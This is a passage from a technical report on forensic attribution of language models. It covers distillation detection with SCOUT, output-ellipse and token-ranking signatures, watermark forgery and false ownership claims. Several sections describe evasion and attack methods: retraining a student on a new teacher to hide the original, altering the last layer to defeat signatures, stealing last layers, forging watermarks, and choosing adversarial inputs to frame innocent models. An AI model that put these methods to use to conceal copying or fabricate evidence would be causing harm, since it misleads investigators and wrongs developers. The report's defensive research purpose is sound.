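One explanation comes from research on how models forget. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to keep the model close to the original, as measured by KL divergence, while supervised fine-tuning can move it arbitrarily far away.

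A simplified case shows why this would preserve a writing habit. Suppose reinforcement learning produces the closest possible model that always answers correctly. That model keeps the original's correct answers in their original proportions and drops the rest:

$$q(y) = \frac{p_0(y)}{P_0(\text{correct})} \quad \text{for every correct answer } y$$

where $p_0$ gives the original model's probabilities. If 90% of its answers contain "Let me" and these are as likely to be right as the others, the new model still uses the phrase in 90% of its answers. If they are right 30% of the time and the others 60%, the figure falls only to 82%. Reinforcement learning has little reason to remove a habit that doesn't affect the reward. Fine-tuning on somebody else's text directly teaches the model different habits.

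Shenfeld and colleagues studied lost abilities rather than signatures, so applying their result to signatures is an inference. The inference fits Meta's watermark experiments, in which light reinforcement learning left most students detectable and a round of supervised fine-tuning hid them from detection.

### When the real teacher may be missing

To test abstention, Jang and colleagues ran SCOUT on the same two groups of 19 students they had used to repeat the reference-based test. One group was trained on maths and the other on conversation. They used the same three teachers as Rawat and colleagues' trials, and the same rule that two sets of questions must agree.

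SCOUT detected 18 of the 19 maths students and 15 of the 19 conversation students. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, SCOUT never identified another model as the teacher, even if they had set the threshold without any of that teacher's students. It clearly outperformed the reference-based test, which detected 11 maths students and 13 conversation students in the same trials and made false detections in both groups.

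None of the 19 students produced a false acceptance, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. Requiring both sets of questions to agree also helped prevent false acceptances. On a single set of maths questions, SCOUT sometimes found a significant lead for a wrong candidate (the smallest p-value was about one in a million), but the other set did not support it.

The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The three teachers had originally written the training text with different randomness settings, so the researchers regenerated it with identical settings and trained the students again. All 19 maths students still moved most towards their own teacher. Answer length alone could not identify all the teachers. The signature remained measurable after the researchers stripped formatting from the answers, since removing the symbols from "## Step 1" still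 leaves "Step 1".

These trials tested students straight after distillation, whereas the trials on R1's descendants always required SCOUT to pick a teacher. So Jang and colleagues have not shown that SCOUT would abstain in a case investigators will often face, where a model has had further training and its teacher is missing from the list.

### Relatives and lookalikes

SCOUT is much worse at choosing between closely related models. In a separate test, it assigned seven public students of R1 to the right teacher from a list of ten candidates. When Jang and colleagues added the other six students to the list each time, SCOUT chose R1 for only one of the seven. The other text-only methods did equally badly, while the reference-based test still got six right.

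The added models had also learned from R1, and some shared a base model with the suspect, so they could easily resemble the suspect more than R1 did. Calibration can make this worse because R1's students write like R1, which lowers the other candidates' average distance from R1 and makes the suspect's closeness to R1 look less unusual. But R1 was also the top match only once without calibration, so the added models' resemblance to the suspect was probably the main problem.

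SCOUT might correctly suggest that a suspect model learned from R1 or a similar model, yet identify another developer's student model as the teacher. That result could be a useful lead, but it would be poor evidence against the student model's developer or for the claim that the suspect's developer had queried the student model.

More recent work can identify a model's teacher from its text, though the results could easily be overread. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted separate copies of an open language model to text from GPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked which copy best predicted a suspect model's text. The method identified the right teacher family for all six public models whose teachers were known, attributing between 63 and 94% of each model's texts to that family.

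They then applied the method to commercial models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. It assigned to Claude 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85% of those from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and 85% of those from Zhipu's GLM 5.2. Anthropic accuses all three companies of distilling Claude. It also accuses DeepSeek, but the method assigned 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT.

The Claude results fit Anthropic's account, but Ko and colleagues do not assume that any of these models learned from the family it resembles. There were only three families to choose from, and the resemblance could have come through web pages or another company's model. Grok-4.7 and four Korean models all came out closest to GPT.

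The method can also find that a text fits none of the three families. It did so for at most 0.4% of the texts from seven commercial models, but for 68% and 75% of the texts from Falcon3-7B and Granite-3.0-8B, two models with no reported distillation from those families. Both are small models from 2024 and may write differently because of their age and size, so their results don't show how a large, recent model would score if its developer hadn't used other developers' outputs.

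### How a new teacher hides the old one

The most serious limit on SCOUT appears when a student is later trained on another teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues took 18 students that had each learned from one teacher, then trained each student separately on 800 answers from each of two other teachers, for 36 runs in total. They used SCOUT to identify the teacher at several points.

| Share of the new training completed | Runs in which SCOUT named the new teacher |
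|---|---|
| 5% | 16 of 36 |
| 10% | 29 of 36 |
| 15% | 33 of 36 |
| 25% and later | 36 of 36 |

None of the 18 students that continued with their original teacher switched. In the other runs, SCOUT's answer was correct in that the student had learned from the new teacher, but an investigator would have missed the original teacher.

Removing the new teacher from the candidate list did not solve the problem. In another 18 runs, with 1,000 new answers each, SCOUT still identified the original teacher every time after 2% of the new training, and in 15 runs after 5%. By the end it was right in 6 of 18, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Access to the pre-distillation checkpoint didn't prevent the switch either, as the reference-based test identified the new teacher in 14 of the 18 runs by the end.

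Whether this counts as erasure depends on what happens to the student's ability. The median score rose by 14 percentage points on both GSM8K and MATH-500 when the new teacher's students had been at least as good at maths as the original teacher's, but fell by 11 and 14 points respectively when they had been worse. A copier could therefore hide the original teacher and finish with a better model. But Jang and colleagues did not train comparable students on the new teacher alone, so some or all of the final ability may have come from the new teacher. If all of it did, the copier lost both the signature and the ability it had gained from the original teacher.

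The paper also proves a limit on any test that sees only text. Suppose two training histories are equally likely beforehand, and a test must decide which one a model had. Its average accuracy over the two cases is at most

$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two histories give to any set of possible answers. If TV is 0.2, no test can be right more than 60% of the time. If the histories lead to identical behaviour, every test is guessing. The experiments don't measure TV, so a better text-only test might still find the original teacher. An investigator with the weights might also do better, as Meta's white-box test did when it found students' memory of watermarked text after further training.

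Nobody was trying to defeat the test in these experiments. Jang and colleagues leave deliberate evasion, and rewriting of the training text, to future work. Some evidence suggests that rewording alone would not always be enough to avoid detection. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, told the text of five leading assistants apart with 97.1% accuracy, and the distinguishing patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. They did not test students trained on the rewritten versions. Chen and Du did train such students and still flagged them, but they compared each suspect with only 20 innocent models, so their test could not have shown a false-positive rate much below 5%.

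Jang and colleagues write that "non-detection does not establish non-use". The weight of a negative result depends on what the company did after the suspected distillation. Suppose other evidence puts the probability of distillation at 50%, and SCOUT detects 18 of 19 students and never makes a false accusation. A negative result then lowers the probability to 5%. But if half of all copiers later train on a new teacher, and SCOUT misses every one of them, the same result lowers it only to 34%. If all copiers do so, the probability stays at 50%.

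## The output ellipse: hard to forge, but not inherited

The tests so far measure how closely a suspect resembles a teacher, which is a matter of degree. Log-probabilities also contain a much more exact signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) shows that the outputs of nearly every modern language model lie on an ellipse (an ellipsoid, in many dimensions) determined by the model's final weights. A single set of log-probabilities can identify the model, and there is no known practical way to forge such a set for a large model. But a student trained on its teacher's text doesn't acquire the teacher's ellipse, so the signature can't show distillation.

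### From a sphere to an ellipse

Before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it has a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of the list is the model's hidden width, $d$. The model first normalizes the hidden state, which in simplified form means dividing it by its own length:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2}}$$

Every normalized state has length 1, so it lies on a sphere. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor $\gamma$, adds a shift $\beta$ (which many models omit), and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ to get one score per token:

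$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

These steps stretch, rotate and move the sphere, turning it into an ellipsoid. Llama 3 70B has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its ellipsoid has far fewer dimensions than the space of possible scores, like a flat hoop hanging in a room.

An example small enough to draw has a hidden width of two, three tokens and no shift. Suppose the scores are

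$$\ell_1 = 2\hat{x}_1, \qquad \ell_2 = -\hat{x}_1 + \hat{x}_2, \qquad \ell_3 = -\hat{x}_1 - \hat{x}_2$$

As the hidden state moves around a circle of radius 1, the three scores trace an ellipse in three-dimensional space. It extends 2.45 units from its centre in the long direction and 1.41 in the short one. The hidden state (0.6, 0.8) gives scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −1.4, which the model converts into probabilities of 69.3%, 25.5% and 5.2%.

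### Checking one set of log-probabilities

An investigator who knows this ellipse can work backwards from the log-probabilities to the hidden state. The log-probabilities are −0.366, −1.366 and −2.966, and their average is −1.566. Subtracting the average from each gives back 1.2, 0.2 and −1.4. The first coordinate of the hidden state is then $1.2/2 = 0.6$ and the second is $(0.2 + 1.4)/2 = 0.8$. Since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, the output is on the ellipse.

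If a different model assigns the same tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the same calculation gives the point (0.53, 0.35), whose length is 0.64. This output is off the ellipse, even though both models rank the tokens in the same order and nearly agree on the first token's probability.

For a full-sized model, the check is whether

$$\left\lVert \frac{(CW)^{+}\,C\ell - \beta}{\gamma} \right\rVert = 1$$

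where $\ell$ now stands for the log-probabilities, $C$ subtracts their average and $(CW)^{+}$ reverses the multiplication by $W$. The investigator needs $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but not the prompt or the rest of the model's weights.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The check even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint just before it.

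### What a forger would have to do

Forgery here means producing new log-probabilities that pass the check without having the model's weights. An earlier signature from the same three researchers can be forged. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) identified models by the $d$-dimensional flat subspace that contains their scores. About $d$ outputs are enough to work out that subspace, and any weighted sum of them also lies in it, so a forger can produce unlimited new outputs. Combining outputs this way doesn't work for an ellipse, because the midpoint between two points on an ellipse falls inside it.

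The subspace and the ellipse both come from research on stealing a model's last layer. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the subspace to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, explains how the two constraints fit together. The linear equations that define the subspace determine $W$ only up to an invertible change of coordinates. The quadratic equation that defines the ellipsoid reduces this uncertainty to an unknown rotation. No output can reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden states and adjusting $W$ to compensate leaves every score the same. A forger doesn't need to know it, because rotating a sphere leaves the sphere unchanged.

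The hard part for a forger is finding the quadratic equation. In $d$ dimensions it has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation for them. The forger therefore needs five outputs in the two-dimensional example, but 8,394,752 for a hidden width of 4,096. With fewer outputs, many different ellipsoids fit, and the forger can't tell which is right.

The table gives the number of outputs needed for four models and the cost of collecting them at OpenAI's prices in September 2025.

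| Model | Hidden width | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 131,327 | not given |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most about 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 |

The cost for Llama is hypothetical and assumes GPT-4 Turbo's price. A service typically returns only a few log-probabilities per request, so wider models need more requests for each output. Costs therefore rise faster than the number of outputs.

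The forger must then fit an ellipsoid to the data, which takes time proportional to $d^6$ with the usual methods. Doubling the width $d$ multiplies the number of outputs needed by about 4 and the fitting time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting for widths of 8 to 256 on 64 processors and extrapolated. They estimated 254 years for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 16,167 years for Llama 3 70B, though they warn against taking these figures too literally. Memory is also an obstacle, because storing 8.4 million equations in 8.4 million unknowns would take more than 500 terabytes.

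Smaller models' ellipses are easier to forge. The paper estimates four years for babbage-002, but that figure matches a width of 2,048. At the width of 1,536 given in the table, the same scaling gives about eight months, which a determined forger might accept.

Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden width of 64. The recovered shape and position were close to the true ones, but small errors remained even with about 40,000 outputs. One cause is a tiny constant that real models add during normalization to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves outputs slightly inside the ellipse. This effect is smaller in larger models.

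All this makes the ellipse hard to recover, but doesn't prove that a forger has to recover it. The researchers say "forgery resistance" rather than "unforgeability" because they can't rule out a shortcut. A trivial shortcut exists if the output doesn't have to be plausible. In a model without the shift $\beta$, reversing the sign of every centred score gives another point on the ellipse. This output passes the check, but the least likely token becomes the most likely, so a verifier would also need to reject implausible outputs.

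*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signature with a stronger guarantee, based only on the order in which a model ranks its tokens. A model's last layer allows only a tiny fraction of all possible orders. The paper proves that constructing another layer that allows the same orders is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Some NP-hard problems are easy in typical cases, so this guarantee is weaker than the security expected in cryptography.

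### The ellipse as a shared secret

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse to the secret key in a message authentication code, a standard way to check who sent a message. The sender and receiver share the key. The sender uses it to calculate a short tag from the message, then sends the message and tag together. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match.

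With a language model, the ellipse is the key. The log-probabilities are both the message, because they give the model's predictions for the next token, and the tag, because their position relative to the ellipse shows whether they came from the model. The provider would give the ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the log-probabilities. The provider would have to reveal its last layer to that party, but not the rest of the model or any confidential prompt.

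The user would need to have saved the log-probabilities as well as the text. The third party would have to be trustworthy, because anyone who can check the tags in a shared-key system can also create them.

Because each check covers a single token position, somebody could also collect valid outputs from different conversations and arrange them to spell out an answer the model never gave. The provider could guard against this by keeping a record of every output, but that would be expensive. Alternatively, the verifier could use the log-probabilities, which contain a lot of information about the preceding text. If the later outputs imply a different beginning from the one presented, somebody has probably spliced the sequence together.

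### Why a student has its own ellipse

A student trained on text never receives the teacher's $W$, $\gamma$ or $\beta$. It starts with its own last layer, and training adjusts that layer to make the teacher's words more likely. If the student's hidden width differs from the teacher's, its ellipsoid also has a different number of dimensions.

A student that matched all of the teacher's probabilities exactly would also match its ellipse, but ordinary distillation only brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the three-token example, the second model's probabilities were all within six percentage points of the first's, yet its output was clearly off the first model's ellipse. The researchers didn't test distilled students, but the Olmo result is strong indirect evidence that students don't inherit the ellipse. If two successive checkpoints of one model have distinguishable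 ellipses, a separate model trained on that model's text is very unlikely to share its ellipse.

The ellipse is visible in a model's outputs, but the model's own weights determine it, so, like Coslett's structural layer, it doesn't reveal the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, trained a Qwen model on R1's answers. The ellipse would still identify Qwen if that training left the model's last layer unchanged, and would match neither Qwen nor R1 if the layer changed.

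A copier with access to more than the teacher's text is a partial exception. *Clone What You Can't Steal* describes reconstructing a teacher's output matrix from leaked scores, then distilling the rest of the model around it. Such a student could share the teacher's subspace but not necessarily its ellipse, because the subspace method recovers the matrix only up to a change of coordinates.

In the lecture *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, Finlayson (2026) says that distinguishing fine-tuning from distillation is an open problem. He also warns that models trained on similar data can behave alike without any copying.

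### Identifying the model behind a service

The ellipse is better suited to identifying which model a service is running. Finlayson's lecture gives the example of Reflection 70B, which its developer announced in September 2024 as the world's best open model. A critic soon alleged that the online version was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the word "Claude" filtered out. An ellipse check could settle a dispute like this from one set of log-probabilities, if the service returned them and the investigator had the suspected model's ellipse.

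Few services return enough information for this check. It needs log-probabilities for at least $d$ tokens, which means thousands for a large model, whereas Coslett's method needs about seven. In the three-token example, an investigator who sees only the first two tokens knows just the gap between their scores. The model can produce any gap up to 3.16, so a gap of 4 would rule the model out, but a gap of 1 would be almost no evidence.

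According to the ellipse paper, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that let users obtain log-probabilities, and only for a few models through workarounds. A company that secretly rerouted customers to Claude would therefore probably have had no log-probabilities from Claude to pass on. It could return none, or use its own model to calculate some for Claude's text. In the second case, the ellipse would identify the company's model, even though Claude had written the answer.

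### Changing the last layer

A matching ellipse is strong evidence that two models share their final weights. If a company took another developer's model and retrained only the earlier layers, the ellipse would stay the same. But changing $W$, $\gamma$ or $\beta$ generally changes the ellipse, and a copier can do that with a little fine-tuning.

*A Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Yang and Wu, 2024) tested whether copies of Google's Gemma keep the original's subspace signature after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. It measured how far the copies' outputs fell from the original subspace. With adapters in the attention layers, the average distance stayed at about 0.0001. With adapters in the last layer, it rose to about 700,000, more than the 550,000 for the separately trained Gemma 2. By this test, a copy with a lightly altered last layer looked no more closely related to the original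 than a different model did.

Yang and Wu could still recognise the altered copies with a looser test, which counted how many new dimensions 300 outputs from each model added to the original subspace. The altered copies added 11 to 22, while Gemma 2 added 300, the maximum possible. The test works because a LoRA adapter changes the last layer in only a few directions. Retraining the whole layer could change all of them. The ellipse paper offers no comparable test that tolerates small changes.

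The ranking signature is just as fragile. One training step, which changed no weight in a small Pythia model by more than about 0.0001, left the model unable to produce any of the 100 full rankings tested. This sensitivity helps check whether supposedly leaked weights are genuine, because even a close imitation would fail. But a thief can make a stolen model fail the same check by training it for one more step.

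## Forged evidence and false accusations

Students don't inherit their teacher's ellipse, so a forger can't acquire it by training. But most signatures that investigators use to detect distillation can be forged, because if a student can pick up a signature by training on the teacher's text, somebody else can do the same on purpose. A copier could do this to point investigators to another teacher. An accuser who wants to claim a competitor's model may be able to do so without changing it, by designing a test that an innocent model will fail.

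### What a watermark shows if others can imitate it

An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, showed that someone who trains a model on watermarked text can then produce new text with the same watermark. A watermark in a text therefore doesn't prove that the owner of the watermark key put it there.

A very low p-value doesn't rule out forgery. It is the probability that text written without any influence from the key would match the key at least this well, but the key does influence forged text. Ruling out chance doesn't identify the source, which could still be the owner's model, one of its students, a person who copied its text, or a forger.

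Suppose one innocent suspect in a hundred has learned from forged text. The test's false-positive rate is then at least about 1%, whether its p-value is 0.001 or $10^{-20}$. In the earlier example of 10,000 suspects, a model flagged at that false-positive rate had an 81% chance of being distilled. Catching every real copy would raise that chance only to 84%.

Forensic scientists distinguish class characteristics, such as the tread on every shoe of one design, from individual characteristics, such as a cut in one sole. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, lists these among the terms that people often confuse. A watermark with a secret key is supposed to be an individual characteristic, but it becomes more like a class characteristic once others can reproduce it.

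A provider that stores its model's outputs can check whether the model generated a disputed text. This check is less useful in a distillation case, where the evidence is usually new text from the suspect model.

Adding a false signature also may not remove the real one. Pan and colleagues trained a student on two watermarked teachers, and it carried both marks, though each was harder to detect. So an investigator who finds the mark of a permitted teacher should still test for others.

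Because forgery is possible, a guilty company can also claim that somebody else planted the evidence. That defence is more convincing if the company can find the forged text in its training data.

### When the accuser chooses the test

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of dishonest accusers. In the disputes it describes, an accuser who owns a model claims that a suspect's model is a copy of it, and a judge tests both models to decide. A suspect can copy a model by reusing its weights or by training another model on its answers, which is a form of distillation.

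Before any dispute, the accuser registers a set of test inputs and the unusual answers that only the accuser's model and its copies should give. The judge later runs these inputs through a model $F$ and calculates the share of matches:

$$M(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[F(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $x_i$ is a test input, $y_i$ is the registered answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The judge accepts the claim if both models score above a threshold and the accuser registered first.

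An accuser can make an innocent model fail the test by registering pictures altered to cause errors. Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier give the wrong answer, and pictures altered to cause errors in one classifier often cause errors in others trained for the same task. Suppose the accuser registers 100 altered pictures of cats that its own model labels "dog". An independent model may make the same mistakes because of the alterations, yet copying would seem a good explanation to anyone who didn't know about them, because an independent model should recognise most cats.

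Registering the inputs early doesn't prevent false accusations, because the inputs can also fool models that nobody has built yet. The accuser needs training data similar to the suspect's, so models trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim. But the accuser's own model can be much worse than the suspect's. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, an accuser with a 75% accurate model could still claim one that was 86% accurate.

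Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership. Ten plant a watermark in the model itself, one changes a small share of the answers that customers receive, and five rely on accidental signatures. All 16 require running test inputs through the suspect model. They attacked six of the schemes, including at least one of each type.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a suspect model whose architecture and training data both differ from those of the accuser's model. The first two columns of figures come from honestly chosen inputs, and the last from the dishonest accuser's inputs.

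| Scheme | Highest score of an innocent model | Lowest score of a copy | Innocent model, dishonest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on unrelated images | 10% | 48% | 94% |
| Watermark tied to normal training data | 2% | 64% | 69% |
| Watermark in normal-looking images | 23% | 100% | 94% |
| Changed answers to customers (DAWN) | 1% | 76% | 69% |
| Errors shared only with copies | 28% | 87% | 94% |
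| Dataset inference | 90% | 73% | 100% |

The last row uses a scaled measure of effect size instead of a share of matches. Dataset inference tests for signs that the suspect trained on the accuser's data.

If the judge sets the threshold halfway between the first two columns, the false claim succeeds against all six schemes. If the judge requires a score at least as high as that of the lowest-scoring real copy, four of the six false claims succeed. The paper's text lists only the watermark in normal-looking images as resisting this stricter threshold, but its figures show that DAWN also did in this test. A strict threshold also makes it easier for a real copier to escape, because weakening the signature slightly is enough. The copies in this test were fine-tuned versions of the accuser's own model, so an ordinary student might score lower and escape more easily.

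Liu and colleagues also tried to claim the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, without knowing its architecture or training data. Their false claims passed even the strict threshold for all six schemes. Dataset inference gave Amazon's model a score of zero with honest inputs and 99.9% with dishonest ones. The score of zero means the model's training data probably did not overlap with the accuser's.

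These experiments used image classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels, so the success rates may not apply to language models. But the tests for language models also leave the accuser many choices. An accuser could ask a question that most assistants answer the same way, and the answer would seem to identify almost any of them. In a test such as Rawat and colleagues', an accuser could also leave the real teacher off the list of candidates. Leaving it off sometimes produced a false match even when nobody was trying to manipulate the test.

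### A target fixed in advance

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in tests that directly compare two models' outputs. Unusually easy pictures can make independent models look related, because the models all answer correctly with high confidence.

The attack's results varied between the three methods. With ModelDiff, the average distance between independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on pictures of dogs, below the 0.108 for real copies. With Zest, it fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the copies' 0.095. SAC could hardly distinguish copies from independent models even before the attack.

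Their solution is to register a specific pattern as well as the inputs. The owner chooses 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo, and adjusts the inputs until the model's responses reproduce it. A suspect matches if at most 80 bits are wrong. If an innocent model's bits behaved like independent coin tosses, the chance of a match would be

$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256} \approx 10^{-9}$$

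This calculation can't rule out a false claim, because a dishonest accuser would try to choose inputs for which the bits don't behave like coin tosses. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence. They tried to find inputs that would also produce the pattern in independent models, but the error rates of those models hardly changed.

Without an attack, the two versions of the method recognised all 48 copies, including eight trained on the original models' answers, and made no false matches in 144 tests on independent models. Five earlier methods that also needed only outputs wrongly flagged between 4% and 40% of the independent models. However, the main tests covered two small image architectures and two datasets, and reused the same few dozen models. Even if all 144 tests had been independent of one another, finding no false matches would still be consistent with a true false-match rate of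 up to about 2%.

### Innocent exposure and honest mistakes

A model can test positive for a watermark when nobody has forged anything. If people post Claude's watermarked answers on public forums and a developer trains on those pages, the resulting model may learn the watermark even though the developer never sent Claude a request. The test would correctly show that the model had learned from Claude's text, but not that the developer had harvested that text from Claude.

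Better statistics can't solve this problem, because the model has learned the real key's pattern. Meta's answers-only test failed at marked shares of 10% or less with its longest window, so a little marked text from the web would probably not trigger it. A more sensitive test would help catch copiers who mix their data, but it might make the problem worse by also catching more developers who found marked text by accident.

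A provider could give suspected distillation accounts a separate key to help distinguish harvesting from training on public web text. Xu, Robey and colleagues already suggest switching their fingerprint on only for suspicious requests. Text marked with the separate key should be rare on the public web, so a match would be better evidence of harvesting. It still wouldn't show whether the account holder trained the model or a company that bought resold transcripts did.

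Some tests also flag models that were never exposed to the accuser's model or its text. Dataset inference gave one innocent model a score of 90%, higher than the 73% for a real copy. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues explain in *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, the slides for a talk on the same study, that this happens naturally when two models have similar training data. Many language models train on many of the same web pages, so similar data would be weak evidence of copying.

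The accusation against Upstage seems to have been an honest mistake, but it could have done serious harm. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required companies to build their models from scratch. The first evaluation, which would eliminate one of five teams, began four days after the accusation. According to Asia Business Daily, the accuser said in his apology that he had thought it right to alert the public before doing more internal checks. Sionic AI itself later estimated that the weights he had compared made up less than 0.0002% of the model.

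Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports that the Korean industry unanimously called for a scientific and transparent verification system. Researchers have proposed several parts of such a system, but each covers only some of the ways an accusation can go wrong.

### Commitments made before the dispute

To make a cryptographic commitment, the owner publishes a short code calculated from the key or the test inputs. The code reveals nothing about them but prevents the owner from changing them later. A trusted timestamp shows when the owner made the commitment.

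Without a commitment, an accuser could try many watermark keys on an innocent model and report only the best match. With 1,000 unrelated keys, the chance that at least one gives a p-value of 0.001 or less is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Committing to a single key prevents this. But an owner could commit to thousands of keys and reveal only one, so the register should record how many keys each owner has committed to.

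Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp. If a suspect model has no timestamp, an accuser can design inputs specifically for it. This makes the fraud easier to commit and harder to expose, because the inputs need not fool any other model the judge tries.

A watermark test can be unreliable even if the owner commits to the key early. With some of Chang and colleagues' keys, the test flagged innocent models far more often than its nominal false-positive rate. An owner could choose a key like that before the suspect model existed, and the commitment would still be valid. A neutral party could prevent this by drawing the key at random.

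### Neutral inputs and decoy keys

A judge, rather than the accuser, could choose the test inputs. For most watermarks that an owner plants in a model, the judge would have to do this before every release, even though most models are never disputed. For most tests of accidental signatures, the judge could wait until someone makes an accusation. Having a judge choose the inputs doesn't work for DAWN, whose inputs come from customers, or for dataset inference, because the accuser can manipulate the training data beforehand.

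A neutral party may also choose questions that miss real copies, as programming questions did with Meta's maths student models. The accuser often knows best which questions the copier asked, so the judge might let the accuser name the subject and then draw questions on that subject at random.

Another approach is to require a mathematical proof that the accuser followed the scheme. For watermarks, Liu and colleagues note that the accuser could choose dishonest inputs before the steps the proof covers. For accidental signatures, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which they consider far too much computation.

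Decoy keys help avoid accusing a suspect that merely writes like the teacher, because the real key then has no advantage over the decoys. But the real key should still rank first if the suspect learned from forged or publicly posted text, so decoys don't help in that case. The owner also knows which key is real and could favour it when preparing the text or choosing the settings. A neutral examiner could generate the decoys and run the comparison without knowing which key belongs to the owner.

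### Innocent control models

Liu and colleagues recommend that the judge train several independent models and test them with the accuser's inputs. If the test identifies these models as copies too, the judge should reject the claim. The judge needs suitable training data for the models but can reuse them in later cases. An accuser could learn how the models behave over repeated disputes and design inputs that don't identify them as copies, so the researchers suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them.

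Few judges could train a control model comparable to Claude or Qwen. The rest would have to use models published by other companies, some of which may have learned from the same teacher. A judge could then mistake a false match for a correct detection, or reject a sound test because it flagged a supposedly innocent control.

Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many control models. Even if none tests positive, the judge needs about 300 to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With only ten, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% at the same confidence level. A few controls can still expose an obviously bad test, as the single Microsoft model did in the Upstage case.

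An innocent company could also train its model to resist altered pictures. Liu and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 model, which reduced the matches from 94% to 32.5%, still above the 29% halfway threshold for one of the watermarks. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it can take 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. It would be unfair to expect every innocent developer to train this way.

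### Measurement inside trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains how an outsider can check what is running there. The processor calculates a code that identifies the loaded software, then signs that code with a key traceable to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. A verifier checks the signature and the code.

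A signed measurement could help with the rerouting that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek by showing that an investigator had tested the named model and not a different one behind the same service. Coslett's technical note *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* points out that current systems check files, credentials and software agents but don't verify which model is computing an answer.

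The investigator would still have to trust the chip's maker and the software that performs the measurement. A company could also offer one model for inspection and serve another to its customers, unless the hardware also checked the live service. The signature shows only that the test ran as described, so trusted hardware will not correct a test that wrongly counts traits common among models as evidence of copying.

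### Coslett's proposal for proof without disclosure

In what Coslett calls the Trust Paradox, an owner can't prove that somebody stole its weights without disclosing them, and a suspect can't prove its innocence without disclosing its training data. A court can reduce this problem by letting an independent expert examine the material in confidence, but companies in different countries may not accept the same court or expert.

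Upstage's chief executive responded by presenting training logs and checkpoints to about 70 industry and government officials, with around 2,000 people watching online at a time, according to Digital Today. Those records were useful because the accusation concerned copied weights. They would be less useful against an accusation of distillation, since a company can train a model from scratch on another model's outputs. The checkpoints would look like those of any other model, so the company would need to show what was in the training data.

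In the follow-up to his distillation experiments, Coslett proposes three tiers of proof that would reveal less.

| Tier | What the owner could prove | State of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Committed distance | A secret signature lies within a set distance of a public reference point | Implemented |
| Trusted hardware | The hardware measured that signature correctly | Tested on six models |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | The signature was calculated correctly, without relying on trusted hardware | Not built |

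A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In the first tier, the verifier sets the permitted distance and learns whether the signature falls within it, but doesn't see the signature. The verifier still has to trust that the owner measured the model honestly.

The second tier removes that need by taking the measurement inside protected hardware. Coslett ran 1,536 measurements across six models on an Nvidia H100 system without a failure. This is good evidence that the procedure works on ordinary models, but six is a small sample, and the result doesn't show how well the system would resist cheating.

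The third tier would need a proof of the whole calculation, from the weights to the signature. Coslett treats this as an open problem and has stated in advance which results would count as failure. One condition is that the arithmetic, even with rounding, must be precise enough to distinguish the two most similar models in his collection of 23.

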